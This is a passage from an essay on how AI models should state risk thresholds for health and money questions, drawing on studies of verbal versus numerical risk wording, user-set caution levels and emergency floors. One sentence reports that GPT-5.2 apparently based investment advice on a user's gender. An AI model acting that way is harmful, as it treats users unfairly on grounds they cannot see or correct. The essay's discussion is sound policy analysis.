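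In medicine, adding a word to a number may even do harm. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of official leaflets and labels. In one trial of 339 people, adding a word such as "common" to a numerical range raised people's estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, significantly for four. An earlier review, *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*, found only two studies of this question, one with mixed results and one with no effect.

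All these experiments tested words for probabilities. Calling a danger "negligible" means judging it small enough to ignore, so a numerical range beside the word would define the speaker's threshold, not the size of the danger. The results still suggest that an assistant stating its threshold should give the risk and the threshold as numbers, side by side, and leave out "negligible".

One objection is that many people are bad with numbers, and Mandel and Irwin's participants did agree with the definitions more often if they scored higher on a test of numeracy. But about 11% of those who saw only a word gave roughly 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimates, as if they couldn't turn the word into a number. Almost nobody did this when the forecast contained numbers. The form of the number also matters. Yang and colleagues report that some readers judge risks more accurately from frequencies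 such as "1 in 1,000" than from percentages. The harder part of the stated reply is its last two sentences, where the user has to compare a liver injury with 1,000 mornings.

Length is a more serious problem. The sample reply has three sentences on the threshold for one side effect, and a leaflet may list dozens. Yang and colleagues describe American medicine guides as excessively long. In a test of three European leaflets, people found only 75% of the topics they were looking for, although they understood about 90% of what they found.

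The experiments suggest that a developer would achieve little by publishing its thresholds on a separate page to save space. In the 2009 study, letting participants open the table of definitions helped only slightly. Only about 55% of Mandel and Irwin's participants who had seen the full definitions chose to look at them again, and those who did were still less accurate with words alone than people who saw numbers in the forecast.

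A better way to save space is to state the threshold only when it could matter. Douglas, explaining when scientists can ignore the consequences of an error, says the chance of being hit by a meteorite is too small to be worth considering. This leaves the threshold unstated, but hardly anyone would object, because the risk is far below nearly everyone's threshold for taking precautions. The 1-in-1,000 risk from the tablet is different because sensible people's thresholds fall on both sides of it.

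### Letting users choose how cautious to be

A threshold set by the user is the most likely to reflect the user's own judgement, and the assistant can still give an answer. This option follows Jeffrey's suggestion to decide each case separately. It also has support from Sun and colleagues, who found that the models' attitudes to risk covered a narrower range than people's, so no assistant's default would suit every user.

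The threshold could come from a setting, from questions, or from past conversations. A setting can't simply be a probability, for the reason the Court gave in *Montgomery*: a percentage alone ignores how bad the harm is. A setting could instead change how heavily the assistant weighs every harm. If *k* is the weight the user chooses, the assistant would recommend a precaution when

*p* > *c*/(*k* × *L*).

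At *k* = 1, the threshold for the blood test is 1 in 500, as in the sample reply. A cautious user who chose *k* = 4 would lower it to 1 in 2,000, and the assistant would recommend the test. The same setting would work for both a mild headache and a stroke, because *L* already accounts for how bad each one is.

The same *k* might serve for both health and money. Sun and colleagues cite decades of research that treats a person's attitude to risk as a lasting trait that carries over between subjects. The assistant would still need to know about *c* and *L* each time, because a wealthy freelancer may be able to cope with a bad investment but not with months of illness.

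Questions can supply that information, but they make the conversation longer, so they are worth asking only if the answers could change the advice, as they could for the tablet. In the sample reply, the assistant asks about time off work and the effects of a long illness, which most people can describe, instead of asking the user to name a probability. It then does the arithmetic itself.

Inferring the user's threshold from past conversations takes no effort from the user. It can also reveal dangers that don't show in a single question, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health conversations suggested. Facts are safer to reuse than impressions. If the user mentioned last month that they have no sick pay, the assistant can take this into account and say so. If it guesses from their stories about motorbikes that they like danger, and doesn't tell them, they can't correct it. The assistant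 might also base its guess on something it shouldn't use, as GPT-5.2 did with gender in its investment advice.

One objection is that people don't have a settled threshold. Many people in the American household survey changed their answers about financial risk, and someone who has never thought about liver injuries may make up an answer on the spot. This is a good reason not to store one answer and apply it for years. The objection is weaker for questions about circumstances, such as whether someone has sick pay, because those answers don't depend on mood. When an answer about attitude changes, asking why can show whether the person made a mistake or changed their mind, at least in simulated conversations. If the decision is still close after the user has answered, the assistant can say so.

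Manipulation is harder to prevent, because a question can steer the user without stating anything false. "Would you like to be sure your liver is fine?" and "Do you want to spend a morning on a test you almost certainly don't need?" ask for the same decision, but a clinic that sells blood tests would prefer the first wording and an insurer the second. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people communicating numerical estimates chose their language strategically when they wanted to persuade. Letting the user set the threshold also allows whoever wrote the question to say afterwards that the user made the choice. Developers could reduce the danger of manipulation by publishing their questions and using the same wording for everyone, regardless of what the business running the assistant wants to sell.

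The last objection is that users can't consent for other people. If the user's eight-year-old daughter is taking the tablet, the user's answer about taking a morning off is still relevant, but their own taste for risk isn't, because she is the one who could become ill. If the tablet causes drowsiness and the user drives to work, the assistant never asks the other people on the road what risk they would accept. A user's setting should therefore apply only to risks that the user alone bears, and an assistant would have to ask who the question is about before applying it. For a child, the assistant could use a cautious default, although someone must choose it.

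### Giving the facts and no verdict

An assistant that leaves out the verdict doesn't need to know or guess the user's values. It respects people who want to decide for themselves, and it leaves less room for a developer or a business to push them. It can still state the risk as a number, which the chatbots in Jackson and colleagues' test often did not do.

A frightened user may also find "1 in 1,000" much less alarming than "rare". Yang and colleagues describe a study of 120 people taking statins, in which those told that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, while those given the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* reports similar results from 939 American adults who read about a Covid-19 vaccine. On average, they put the chance of fever at 41.4% when they read a word and at 15.4% when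 they read a number.

To leave out the verdict, an assistant has to avoid words like "unlikely" as well as "negligible", because people can hear them as advice. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) told people that a financial adviser had described a stock as, for example, "unlikely" to rise substantially or as having "about a 25% chance" of doing so, without recommending anything. In the second of two experiments, the 601 participants thought the words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and the numbers did the reverse. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice.

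Their results also suggest why an adviser might resist this. When an event with a low forecast probability didn't happen, people considered the adviser more credible if the forecast had been in words. When it did happen, the adviser lost less credibility if the forecast had been in numbers. If the same is true of health advice, the 999 people who stay well would trust an assistant more if it had said "a liver injury is unlikely" than if it had said "1 in 1,000", and the one person who is injured would trust it less.

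The wording around a plain number can also affect the reader. In a double-blind trial that Yang and colleagues review, everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard negative description of side effects, 54.5% blamed symptoms on the tablet, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive one. "The other 999 don't" in the sample reply is a positive statement of this kind. It's true and probably helpful, but whoever wrote it chose the positive wording on the user's behalf.

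The main difficulty is that people eventually have to act. Jeffrey pointed out that someone unsure whether the ice on a lake will hold can adjust a bet to fit their doubts, but can't arrange to fall in only part way. The person with the tablet will either have the test or not. Someone awake at two in the morning, convinced that their liver is failing, may be unable to decide what to do from the number alone. They might also have wanted a recommendation, and refusing to give one doesn't respect that wish. Doctors can still recommend an option after *Montgomery*.

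The facts-only reply could describe the decision without making it. It might add that the test makes most sense for people who can easily spare a morning or would lose their income if they fell ill, and least sense for people in neither position. Users could then see which description fits them. Alternatively, the assistant could give a recommendation to anyone who asks for one and state the threshold it used.

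### A floor for emergencies

Whichever design a developer prefers for ordinary questions, it will work poorly for someone who is already in danger. If the user's skin turned yellow, which can be a sign of liver failure, asking about their attitude to mornings would waste time. A sensible design would let users choose in most cases but keep a minimum level of caution that no setting could switch off.

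The assistant would apply the user's threshold or the floor's, whichever is lower. Suppose the floor required it to recommend same-day care whenever the chance of a grave harm was above 1 in 100. A user with a threshold of 1 in 50 would still get that advice once the chance passed 1 in 100, while a user with a threshold of 1 in 500 would get it once the chance passed 1 in 500. In practice, the floor would work better as a list of symptoms than as a probability, because users can see whether their skin is yellow and a list doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of *p*.

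A floor overrides some reasonable choices. Someone dying of cancer who has decided against further hospital treatment doesn't need an assistant to send them there for every new symptom. But a floor on advice restricts people less than a rule about treatment would, because users can ignore advice. An assistant could also give the warning once and then drop it, as OpenAI already asks its models to do when users make risky plans.

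Someone would have to decide where to set the floor, and every candidate has an interest in the answer. Developers already set one, since no business or user can switch off OpenAI's rule about imminent physical danger, but fear of lawsuits may make them too cautious. Insurers and health services pay for needless visits, so they might prefer a higher threshold. Physicians know the most about the probabilities, but they disagreed in the triage studies, and the risk of illness falls on patients. Most patients, though, don't know how a crowded emergency department affects the other people waiting.

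The threshold should probably be set by a public body that includes clinicians, patients and those who pay for care, with developers responsible for applying its decision. Medicines regulators are a precedent, because they already specify much of what a leaflet must contain. Governments have also set explicit thresholds. Douglas gives the acceptable lifetime risk for cancer-causing chemicals in the United States as 1 in 1,000,000. People can't choose their own threshold for pollution in a shared water supply, so an official one makes sense there.

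Publishing such a figure doesn't reveal the assumptions used to set it. The dioxin study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an extra cancer in 1 rat in 100. Regulators therefore had to assume either that small doses were harmless or that they carried a small risk. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin as countries that didn't, such as the United States. A body that set an emergency floor for assistants would need to publish its assumptions as well as its list of symptoms.

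The wording would also need testing. Yang and colleagues describe a test of an American label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Of 710 people, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence right: check the person, give the drug and call the emergency services. An assistant's emergency advice could fail in the same way if most users understood the warning but missed the instruction to go to hospital tonight.

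### Testing the designs against each other

Work from 2025 and 2026 contains parts of these designs, but none of the evidence from it here comes from real users. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson's proposal for discussing values with a language model is untested, and Bakshi and colleagues put their clarifying question to simulated clients. Evidence about what real people do is limited even for printed leaflets. Yang and colleagues found many studies of whether patients understand the information, few of whether they act on it, and none that directly showed a reduction in medication errors or harm.

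A trial could compare the three replies about the tablet. Researchers would first ask people how bad several months of illness would be for them and how hard it is to spare a morning, then repeat the questions later to see how stable the answers are. They would give each person one of the replies at random, offer a real choice about a test, and record how often the choice fitted the person's own answers. They would need to report results separately for people who are anxious or bad with numbers, since a reply could do well on average and still fail them. If the facts alone led those people to choices that fitted their answers as often as the other two replies did, the main argument for giving a verdict would be much weaker.
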